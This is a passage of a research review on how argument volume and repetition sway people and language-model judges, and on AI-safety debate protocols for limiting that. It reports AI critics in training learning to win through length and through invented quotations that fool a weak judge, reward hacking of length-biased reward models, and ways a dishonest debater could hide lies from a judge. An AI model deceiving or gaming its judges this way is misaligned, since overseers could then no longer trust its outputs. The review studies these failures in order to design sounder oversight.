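If people are persuaded because they think about the arguments, getting them to think harder should change how much they are persuaded. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tried to do this by making some of the messages interactive. One was on immigration (1,862 Americans) and the other on teachers' political views in schools (1,819). GPT-4 tried to change each participant's existing position. Some people read a generic message, some read one tailored to their background, and some had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued with them. For others, GPT-4 offered no arguments and asked questions to encourage them to find their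 own reasons to change their minds.

Most versions moved people by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Arguing with the AI was no more persuasive than reading the generic message, and the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points. The version without arguments was often the least persuasive.

Argyle and colleagues say that the ELM may need revising, but they urge caution, with good reason. GPT-4's arguments were similar across the conditions, whereas a full test of the theory would compare strong arguments with weak ones. If the arguments were of middling quality, extra thought could have produced as many objections as favourable thoughts. The conversations were also short, and may not have made people think much harder than reading did.

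Hackenburg and colleagues did find that conversation moved people further than a 200-word message, by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. Their conversations lasted longer than Argyle's and had room for more claims than the message, so the advantage may have come from the extra information. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, with 903 participants, one message tailored to a person's conspiracy theory was about 79% as effective as a full conversation.

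### Shortcut or evidence

The people in these experiments had to read the messages and write replies, so they were paying at least some attention. According to the ELM, they should therefore have relied less on the number of claims as a cue and more on the content of the claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI, people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by 7. We would expect this if people were responding to the information, but people who judge a case by its length might also rate a longer one as stronger.

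People can also take part in a conversation without assessing every claim in it. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims would come to more than two and a half per minute, including the time people spent writing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether each claim added to the persuasive effect, whether more claims made people more likely to see one that appealed to them, or whether people took the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

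How long the effects last could help show whether people were responding to cues, because under the ELM, attitudes based on cues should fade sooner. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. By these estimates, AI kept at least as large a share of its effect, although it had relied more on volume. But the human figure is too uncertain (−1.1 to 1.9) to rule out that the human persuaders kept a larger share.

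*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), however, reports that a prompt to provide information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the least effective at changing behaviour, such as signing a petition. On the ELM, attitudes based on cues are less likely to change behaviour, so the result fits the shortcut explanation somewhat better. The facts may also have changed what people thought about a policy without giving them a reason to think a petition would help. When the AI in the 2026 experiments gave people facts about what a donation to Save the Children would achieve, they donated 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Professional fundraisers raised donations by only 7 pence.

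The clearest sign that people don't just count claims comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. They showed a third of their participants the chatbot's instructions beforehand, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. These participants heard slightly more claims than those who didn't see the instructions (about 8.9 per conversation versus 8.0), but their views moved only half as far (6.3 points). They also reported arguing back more in their own minds. Listeners who treat claims as evidence should respond roughly this way when they learn that the speaker picked the claims to suit one side. Costello and colleagues found no reliable reduction in persuasion when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, so the order to hide its purpose may have made Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants wary.

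These studies provide little evidence on the other two views. They did not test repetition. Costello and colleagues removed identical claims before classifying them, but two wordings of the same point could still count as two claims. There is no sign that extra claims weakened a case on average, but the researchers did not deliberately add weak ones.

Overall, the view that people treat claims as evidence fits the results at least as well as the view that they use the number of claims as a shortcut. That doesn't mean people were right to be persuaded, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models positions from both the left and the right, and the models could find plenty of claims for either.

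## Language models as judges of long and repetitive arguments

In experiments, some language models favor longer answers when they act as judges, and some rate a claim as more credible when it is repeated several times. Other models show little sign of either tendency.

### How a language model reaches a verdict

An LLM judge usually receives a question, two texts and an instruction to pick the better one. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, write this as

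*y* = *J*(*Q*, *A*, *B*)

where *Q* is the question and *A* and *B* are the texts. The verdict *y* is 1 if the judge prefers *A*, −1 if it prefers *B* and 0 for a tie. Swapping the texts should reverse the sign of *y* and change nothing else, but the verdict often depends on the order. On 1,120 pairs of answers, Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts 76% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 25% of the time. Researchers therefore often ask for each verdict twice, once in each order.

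Other judges score each text separately. Developers use one kind, called a reward model, to train chatbots, so a reward model that gives long answers higher scores will tend to produce chatbots that write long answers.

Reward models learn from people's choices between answers, and people may choose a longer answer because it looks thorough. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which reward models learned to give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't make the answers more helpful. Repetition could also affect a model's verdict more directly, because a claim that appears ten times gives the model ten matching passages to draw on.

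Models don't get bored or tired, although long inputs can still make them less accurate. It is less clear whether they have an equivalent of processing fluency. Text that has already appeared is easier for a model to predict, which is somewhat like the ease people feel with familiar text. But a model might also accept repeated claims because it learned to imitate people who do, or because it counts every copy as new evidence. Since the causes may differ, the same remedy may not work for both models and people, even if they respond to repetition in the same way.

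### Longer answers of equal quality

Measuring a preference for length requires pairs of answers that differ in length but not in quality. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded a short answer without adding facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one.

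Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Llama's score would mean it chose the longer answer 72% of the time, if it never declared a tie. With only 50 pairs, a score could be off by nearly 0.3 in either direction by chance. Llama and Gemini Pro clearly preferred longer answers, but GPT-4o and Claude may have had no preference at all. In 16 of the pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original.

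A judge that ignores padding might also fail to penalize answers that are too short. Soumik tested this by cutting 25 detailed answers to about 40% of their length. Each of the five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Llama's choices could just reflect its preference for length, but GPT-4o and Claude seem to have rewarded additional content but not filler.

An argument's layout may matter more than its length. In other pairs with the same content, four of the five judges preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A debater who presents twenty claims as a bulleted list might therefore gain more from the bullets than from the extra words.

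Another way to find answers of equal quality is to use pairs that people have rated as ties. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this with spoken answers and found that every model tested preferred the longer one. This preference had little effect on how the models ranked whole systems, because only about a fifth of the comparisons were ties and the preference didn't favour any particular system. But a debate judge decides one case at a time, so errors that cancel out across many comparisons could still change who wins a debate.

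Newer judges don't necessarily have a weaker preference for length. GPT-4 tended to favour longer answers in work from 2023 and 2024, and its successor GPT-4o was close to neutral in Soumik's test. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than GPT-4o, had one of the strongest preferences for length.

Some reward models now seem to prefer short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models could pick the correct solution to school mathematics problems. One built on DeBERTa, an older language model, was right 84% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. AllenAI's model based on Llama 8B, for example, was right 56% of the time when it was wordy and 81% when it was concise. Developers may have overcorrected for the earlier preference for long answers, or these models may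 have learned that a good solution to a simple problem is usually short.

### Padding with restatements

Soumik's expanded answers could include explanations that some readers would find useful. The 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, describes a stricter test that added only restatements. The researchers took answers that contained a list, had a model reword the list, and added the reworded version to the original answer. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude usually judged the padded answer better, but GPT-4 rarely did.

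More recently, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used one model to make the worse of two answers wordier and measured how consistent the verdicts of another, Qwen 3 4B, remained. Qwen 3 4B is a small model that can either answer at once or reason in writing first.

Without reasoning, the judge was consistent in 59% of difficult chat comparisons and 88% of comparisons on reasoning tasks. When Jayarao and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter, instead of making an answer wordier, the judge was consistent in 84% of both. Wordiness therefore seems to have misled it in the difficult chat comparisons but not in the reasoning tasks, perhaps because errors are easier to spot there. The bridge debate would probably be more like the chat comparisons, since the judge can't settle it by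 checking a calculation.

### Claims that appear more than once

In 2023, Lewis Griffin and colleagues ran psychologists' standard test of the illusory truth effect on text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. The model rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, but not as more interesting, more important or more positive.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, used Griffin's 100 statements to test four newer but small models. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. Repetition raised truth ratings by 1.01 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.98 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B. It made no significant difference for GPT-5-nano (−0.04).

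The two large effects are roughly as big as the human effect. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, five showings raised truth ratings by 0.73 points on a six-point scale, although participants gave their ratings a week later. Qwen also rated repeated statements as more important, by 1.18 points, so it may have been responding to familiarity in general. Gemma's truth ratings rose more than its other ratings.

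Repetition helped most with statements that a model would otherwise have doubted. For Gemma, Bouleimen and colleagues' results roughly follow

rating when repeated = *r* + 0.87 − 0.37 × (*r* − 4)

where *r* is the rating the statement gets when it is new. Repetition raises a statement rated 2 by about 1.6 points and one rated 6 by only about 0.1. If judges respond in the same way, a debater would gain most by repeating his least plausible claims. These models were playing the part of social media users, however, and may have been imitating how such people react. A model that has instructions to judge carefully might behave differently.

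In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked models to judge whether claims were true. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could not know the answers, and presented the claims in news reports from invented outlets. The table gives the percentage of false claims that each model accepted.

| Judge | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
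|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 44 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 50 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 100 | 0 |

Without any report, the judges accepted at most 1% of the claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the reports were almost the only evidence they had. The bridge judge is in much the same position with claims she can't check.

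Llama and phi4 treated two extra copies of a report much as if they were two more witnesses. But ten copies persuaded them less often than three, so persuasion did not simply rise with the number of copies. Part of phi4's drop came from answers that reached the length limit before giving a verdict. The number of outlets also mattered. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

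The small increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant. But the model accepted every claim that appeared in three differently worded reports, which suggests that it took different wording as a sign of separate reporting. Rewording an argument well might therefore fool more capable judges than repeating it verbatim would.

Gemini Pro also overcorrected. Three copies from one source are worth as much as one report, and it had accepted 64% of the claims after one report, so it should have accepted about 64% with the note. Instead, it accepted none and called most of them false. It did better when Metales and colleagues let it answer "unsure", and it gave that answer for every claim with the note.

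Knowledge helps models resist repetition, as it helps people. When a false claim contradicted a well-known fact, phi4 and the two Gemini models accepted it 6% or 7% of the time without a report, and 16% to 31% of the time after three copies of one.

### Many documents on one side

Many AI systems search for documents and add them to the model's input before it answers. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used this setting to compare the effects of repetition and new evidence. Its dataset contains 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web passages. On a sample of 200 questions, the study gave four models up to ten passages that opposed their initial answer. These were either different passages or paraphrases of a single one.

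| Model | Changed its answer after different passages | Changed its answer after paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

All four models changed their answers more often after paraphrases than after different passages. Naphade concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, while the different passages came directly from web pages, and a labelling model had rated three-quarters of the whole collection as weak evidence. Some of the different passages may have been poorly written or barely relevant, which could have weakened the effect of the better ones. Naphade could have ruled this out by having GPT-4o rewrite the different passages too.

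New information had some effect on the models. Those that changed their answers needed fewer passages when the passages were different than when they were paraphrases. With Llama, different passages were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but as the number grew, paraphrases became more persuasive than different passages.

The models changed their answers less often when Naphade first gave them one passage supporting each answer. In that setup, Llama responded more to different passages than to paraphrases, but the smaller models still sometimes responded more to paraphrases. This suggests that an opponent can reduce the effect of repetition on an LLM judge without answering every restatement.

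Asking a language model judge what swayed it may not help. Naphade asked Llama which passage would change its decision most if removed, then removed each passage in turn to check. Llama was right for 26% of the questions. With about nine passages per question, guessing would have been right about 11% of the time.

A model can also overlook a correct answer when more documents support another one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) used 200 questions that each had two correct answers. One answer had one supporting document, while the other had between one and three. Performance fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, because models tended to leave out the answer with less support. The drop was smaller when several AI agents discussed the documents, since one agent could keep defending that answer.

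Repetition can outweigh the credibility of a source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting claims about fictional people, places and organisations. The models generally trusted governments most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse these preferences.

### Arguments inside a debate

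A debate judge has to decide which claims to believe and how the arguments affect each other. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, asked GPT-4o and three other models to rank the arguments in real and fictional debates from strongest to weakest. They compared these rankings with those from a formula that raises an argument's score when other arguments support it and lowers the score when others attack it.

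With simple instructions, the models agreed with the formula most on the shortest quarter of the arguments (a rank correlation of 0.42). The correlations for the other quarters, from shorter to longer, were 0.26, 0.11 and 0.24. After worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.69 at every length. These figures measure accuracy at different lengths and don't show whether the models preferred long arguments.

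Even with worked examples and reasoning, an LLM judge can apparently be less accurate when a debate has many arguments. In debates from the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the average correlation was 0.43 for an act with 11 arguments, but only 0.33 for an act with 39 and 0.28 for an act with 33.

The formula is a questionable standard for this purpose. It gave every argument the same starting score and adjusted it only for the surrounding arguments, so an argument's own quality had no effect on its score. More supporting arguments also raised the score, so the formula partly rewarded number. If a model had correctly dismissed many weak supporting arguments, its judgments would not have matched the formula's scores.

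AI debaters also tend to return to earlier points. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) ran debates on 71 motions in six languages. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 shared the speaking roles, and each debate had eight turns. Another model extracted the arguments, and Lai measured how similar in meaning each one was to the closest earlier argument in the same debate.

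Similarity was consistently higher in Chinese than in English. About 29% of the Chinese arguments were among the most similar fifth overall, compared with 11% of the English ones. Translating the Chinese debates into English removed most of the difference on the main measure, so the difference may largely come from how the measure handles the two languages.

High similarity doesn't always mean repetition. The measure compares each argument with everything either side said earlier, so a rebuttal can score high because it has to mention the claim it denies. People's labels for 200 pairs of arguments correlated only weakly with the measure (0.20). Pairs with very high similarity contained more real repetition, but they also included rebuttals and refinements.

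An LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rated 284 of the English and Chinese debates and tended to give lower scores to those with higher similarity. An increase of 0.01 in similarity was associated with a drop of 0.16 points for how well the arguments developed and 0.10 points for the quality of the final arguments. The judge therefore doesn't seem to have rewarded repetition, at least when rating a whole debate rather than choosing a winner. Telling the debaters to add something new in each turn lowered similarity by about 0.02 in both languages, but the quality of the final arguments improved significantly only in English.

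### Corrections that researchers have measured

The simplest correction for length is statistical. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates how often one chatbot would beat another if their answers were equally long. In simplified form, it fits

log odds that the judge prefers *A* = difference in quality + *b* × difference in length

to many verdicts and then sets the difference in length to zero. Suppose a chatbot wins 65% of its comparisons, which is log odds of 0.62, and its longer answers account for 0.40 of that. The remaining 0.22 corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. This works for averages over many comparisons, but it can't tell whether a particular long answer was padded or simply contained more. A debater with twenty good arguments would lose credit along with one who had padded his case.

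*One Bias After Another* tests a correction inside the reward model meant to cancel the influence of length. When the correct solution was wordy, accuracy rose from 56% to 76% for AllenAI's model and from 71% to 81% for the largest Qwen-based one. Their accuracy on concise correct solutions barely changed. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on wordy correct solutions fell from 84% to 47%, which left it close to guessing on both wordy and concise ones. It seems to have relied on length for most of its apparent skill.

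Having the judge reason before its verdict has had mixed results. It made Qwen 3 4B more resistant to padding, raising its consistency from 59% to 72% on difficult chat comparisons and from 88% to 95% on reasoning tasks. Soumik found no such benefit on the 50 expanded answers. The next table repeats the preference for longer answers under a plain instruction and adds results for two alternatives. The judge reasoned first in both, and in the second it also scored each answer on five criteria and gave a verdict for each order of the answers.

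| Judge | Plain instruction | Reasoning first | Reasoning, criteria and both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Eight of the ten scores moved towards longer answers. With 50 pairs, few of these changes would be convincing on their own, but reasoning and criteria showed no sign of reducing the preference for longer answers overall. The criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have encouraged judges to reward length.

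These results needn't conflict. In Jayarao and colleagues' test, one answer was worse, so a judge that reasoned had an error to find. Soumik's answers were supposed to be equally good, so a judge that reasoned about which was better may have favored the one with extra detail. If so, reasoning would help the bridge judge when one side has made mistakes she can detect, but not when the two cases look equally sound.

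Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning changed the models' probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average. But the models were told to reason after they had already answered, so the reasoning may only have justified those answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning before giving a verdict.

Feng and colleagues had judges write their own criteria for each question before comparing answers. This reduced inconsistency between the two answer orders by 16%, while more reasoning helped only slightly. They didn't test whether judges preferred longer answers, and consistency wouldn't reveal this, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

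Researchers have tried to reduce the effect of repeated claims by changing either the model or its input. Schuster and colleagues trained models further, which reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while preserving at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources. Metales and colleagues instead inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and gave the judge only one report from each group of apparent copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from at least 57% to 9% when the extra reports were copies and to 14% when they were rewrites. Its acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell by a similar amount to phi4's, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

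Rewrites are harder to detect than lightly edited reprints, and they are more like a debater's restatements. Software that looks for shared wording found 92% of the lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models. Metales and colleagues therefore also checked whether a similar later report mentioned any new people, places or organisations. This check separated rewrites from independent reports of the same event almost perfectly, but it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source. It also worked less well when the rewrites included invented details, and phi4 then accepted 34% of the false claims. A debater could exploit the same weakness by adding a new name to each restatement.

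## Rules that limit what a debater gains from making more claims

The bridge judge has twenty claims in front of her and time to check five. If she picks the five at random, her chance of finding at least one false claim is

1 − C(*N* − *f*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where *N* is the number of claims, *f* is how many of them are false, *k* is the number of checks, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

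| Claims | False claims | One random check | Five random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 72% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 40 | 4 | 10% | 43% |

Someone who checks five of a debater's claims will probably catch at least one lie if he has told four, but will usually miss it if he has told only one, which is a problem if his whole case depends on that lie. Even when there are four lies, she will find only one on average. The debater can also make lies harder to find by adding obviously true claims, such as that the bridge crosses a river. Adding twenty of these cuts her chance of catching at least one of the four lies from 72% to 43%.

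The judge also has to decide how to treat claims she hasn't checked. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes that a person should accept an AI system's conclusion only on the basis of checks it has passed. Each check needs a known limit on the chance that a false claim will pass it. That limit has to hold whatever happened earlier in the conversation, because the AI's answers can influence what the person asks next. If the limit is 10%, a false claim has at most a 1% chance of passing two checks. Unchecked claims don't count under this rule, so a debater gains nothing by adding claims the judge won't check. But a sound case that needs eight claims would fail if the judge could check only five.

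### A cap on claims or words

If each side could make only five claims, the judge could check all of one side's claims. The limit would also remove most of the advantage that a long list has with inattentive people and with language models that prefer longer answers.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained one language model to play both a solver, which answered a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker model judged the exchange, and the researchers rewarded each role for winning. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic came to write much longer replies and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solver was right. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess, which kept the training stable.

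With a limited critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training with no critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. These figures show the value of having a limited critic, but the evidence for the limit itself is weaker because it comes from the preliminary runs, for which the paper gives no figures. The limit also applied only to replies, not to the solver's original answer, so the experiment didn't test a cap on a debater who opens with a long list.

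Debaters can respond to a cap on time or words by fitting more claims into it. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes how competitors in American policy debate, who have strict time limits, read their speeches at about 300 words a minute. An AI debater might write in a compressed style that a human judge could barely follow. A cap on claims avoids this but requires someone to count them, and one sentence can contain several. For example, "The oak deck, which dates from 2019, passed its inspection" makes at least three claims.

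Policy debate also forbids new arguments in the closing speeches, which would stop the last speaker from adding claims that nobody can answer. A reply to the same post suggests that debaters should have to make each argument in their first speech unless it responds directly to something new. The judge would have to enforce this and may find it hard to tell a new argument from a fuller version of an old one.

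The main drawback of a cap is that it weakens cases that really do rest on many small pieces of evidence. Starting from even odds, twenty independent inspections with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would together justify 97% confidence that the bridge is safe, while five would justify only 71%. A debater can partly avoid this loss by combining the results into a single claim, such as "all twenty inspections since 2005 had good results". The judge can then use one check to compare that claim with the full inspection record, which would also reveal any bad results the debater had left out.

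A cap on replies can also hide flaws. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that a short limit may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake, and the judge could then accept a wrong answer.

### Merging restatements

Some language models count a reworded claim as further evidence, and people also give repeated claims somewhat more credence. A judge could avoid this by having an assistant or a program merge restatements of the same claim before she reads the case.

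*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program of this kind, built to fix a problem in grading AI-written text. Several grading methods split a text into claims and report the share that are true, so a model can raise its score by repeating something obvious. A biography of Joe Biden that only said ten times that he is human would score 100%.

The program selects a set of claims in which no claim implies another. Among the possible sets, it prefers the one with the greatest total weight, where the weight of a claim is roughly

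*w* = −log P(claim is true, given only obvious facts about the subject)

A claim that would be true of 90% of bridges has a weight of about 0.1, while one that would be true of 10% has a weight of 2.3. "The bridge passed an inspection in May" implies "the bridge passed an inspection", so the program would keep only one, normally the more specific claim because it has more weight.

Under a standard grading method, biographies by the language model Mistral 7B scored 54%, and those by a version trained to repeat easy facts scored 78%. With the program, the scores were 50% and 22%. In another test, Jiang and colleagues changed about half of the true claims in some biographies to false ones and then padded the text with repetitive sentences. The standard method could give these padded biographies higher scores than the accurate originals, but with the program it never did.

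These tests concerned grading, and a debater's restatements may be harder to spot. The program also looks only for claims that imply each other, so it would keep five different claims from one engineer's survey, although they may be worth little more than one independent argument. It might also wrongly merge "inspectors found no cracks in May" with "inspectors found no cracks in June", which would discard real evidence. The judge should therefore be able to see which sentences the program has combined.

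Merging repeated arguments may be more useful before a panel of language models discusses a case than afterwards. Feng and colleagues suggest that an argument that appears early and often can anchor the panel, so that its members build on it instead of reconsidering how to judge the case. They offer this as a possible reason why discussion made verdicts less reliable, but did not test it separately.

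### Letting the opponent choose which claim to check

Random checks are inefficient because most of them land on true claims. If the opponent knows that a particular claim is false, he can point to it and the judge needs only one check. This can work better than random checking even if he is sometimes wrong. When four of the twenty claims are false, one check of his choice is more likely to catch a false claim than five random checks if he picks a false one more than 72% of the time. When only one is false, he needs to be right more than 25% of the time.

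Irving and colleagues show how a debate can also narrow a claim that is too large to check. Suppose one debater states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, but she can ask for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller totals must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in two, and so on. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A debate about the bridge could move from "the bridge is sound" to "the supports are sound" and eventually to the date on one repair record.

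This method assumes that every step has a definite right answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version for uncertain processes. One debater states the probability of each step in turn, and the opponent can stop the debate to challenge any of these probabilities. The judge then rules only on that probability, using random samples. If the opponent never challenges one, the first debater wins.

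Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little a judge would need to read. One debater writes out the result of every step in a calculation, and the other either accepts it or points to one mistake. The judge reads which step he chose, the result claimed for it and the two inputs to it. For a calculation with *s* simple steps, each giving a yes-or-no result, this takes at most

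log₂(*s*) + 3

yes-or-no pieces of information. A million steps would require only about 23. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited ability, however, so it shows what is possible in principle and not how well real debaters would do.

Irving and colleagues' only experiment compared chosen evidence with random evidence. They trained a simple image classifier to recognize handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two computer players then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The correct side won 88.9% of the time, even though they counted an image as a loss for that side if any of the nine wrong digits could win. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player didn't have to commit to one digit at the start. A bridge debater should likewise have to state his position before he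 knows which claim his opponent will challenge. Unlike the players, who couldn't lie about the pixels, a debater can lie about a repair record unless the judge looks it up.

These rules work only if the opponent can tell which claim is false. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater in debates about physics problems could often build a long argument that both sides knew had a wrong conclusion, but neither could find the mistake. The honest debater could then say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that was sound.

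In that situation the judge is back to checking steps at random, and five checks would find a single mistake among eighty steps only 6% of the time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes theoretical progress on this problem through a protocol called prover-estimator debate, and proposes a new protocol with stronger guarantees. But Guan and Hou trained language models to play a prover-estimator game on long reasoning tasks, and they report in *When Debate Fails* that the incentives went wrong even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

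The judge also has to be able to decide whether the claim is true once the opponent has found it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy only when the judging model was above a certain level of ability. If the judge merely takes the opponent's word, the opponent can win by objecting to true claims. When the DeepMind researchers weakened their judge, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solver's answer, and the judge often believed them.

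### Scoring a case by its weakest necessary claim

Showing that one of a debater's twenty claims is false doesn't help much if the judge still gives him credit for the other nineteen. Irving and colleagues' rule that one flaw is enough to defeat a case suggests a way to score it. The debater marks which claims his conclusion needs, and the judge values the case no more highly than the weakest of them. Claims he doesn't mark add nothing to his score. An extra claim can therefore lower his score or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

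Judges sometimes penalize weak arguments without any such rule, but experiments on dilution have produced conflicting results about when they do. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who hears one emotionally convincing point and one misleading point may still believe the first after the opponent has exposed the second. A scoring rule would specify how she should decide such a case, but nobody appears to have tested whether judges would follow it.

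Scoring a case by its weakest claim overrates it when the conclusion needs several independent claims to be true. If it needs twenty and each is 95% likely to be true, the weakest-claim score is 95%, but the chance that all twenty are true is only 36%. With three such claims, the chance would be 86%. The judge should multiply the probabilities in these cases, so that each additional necessary claim lowers the debater's score even if it is as strong as the rest.

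The rule is too harsh on a case that combines many weak signs. Starting from even odds, ten independent inspections, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, together justify 86% confidence, but a judge who went by the weakest would be only 55% confident. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They say this needs experiments because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

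A case can also mislead even when every claim in it is true, as in the exam argument about a friend with a prestigious job. Barnes and Christiano deal with this by adding a question to each round about which answer the stated claims favour. The opponent can then challenge the inference as he would a claim.

### Penalties for claims shown to be false

If false claims cost nothing, a debater may as well include as many as he can. Suppose each claim earns him one point unless the judge finds that it is false, in which case he loses *F* points. With five random checks among twenty claims, the judge has a 25% chance of checking any particular one, so a false claim earns him an average of

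0.75 − 0.25*F*

He therefore gains by lying unless the penalty is more than three points. If he makes eighty claims and she can still check only five, the penalty has to be more than fifteen points. A penalty large enough to deter lying in a short list may be too small for a long one, so the penalty should increase with the number of claims.

Large penalties can also discourage honest claims. A debater who thinks that a claim has a probability *p* of being true can expect it to earn

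*p* + (1 − *p*)(0.75 − 0.25*F*)

With twenty claims and a four-point penalty, a debater benefits from making any claim that is more than 20% likely to be true. If the penalty is eleven points, he should leave out any claim that is less than 67% likely. He might therefore not mention a beam that he thinks has a 40% chance of being cracked, although the judge would certainly want to know about it. A cautious debater might also leave out problems that are even more likely, particularly if he thinks the judge's checks are unreliable.

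One remedy is to let debaters state probabilities and to score them for accuracy. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. If the judge simply prefers whoever was closer, a debater who says 99.99% will beat one who honestly says 98%, and will do so 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the difference between their scores is

log(probability the first gave to what happened) − log(probability the second gave to what happened)

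The overconfident debater gains 0.02 points if the claim is true and loses 5.3 if it is false, so he loses about 0.09 on average. With this kind of scoring, the bridge debater can report a 40% risk instead of pretending to be sure.

Barnes and Christiano also deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing which claim to pursue next. Without this deduction, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and keep the debate from reaching something the judge could settle. They introduced these rules in response to problems in practice debates and did not run a controlled comparison. The penalty for excess words in the DeepMind experiment did change what the critic wrote, but it was based on length rather than on whether the critic's claims were false.

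### Rating each claim when it first appears

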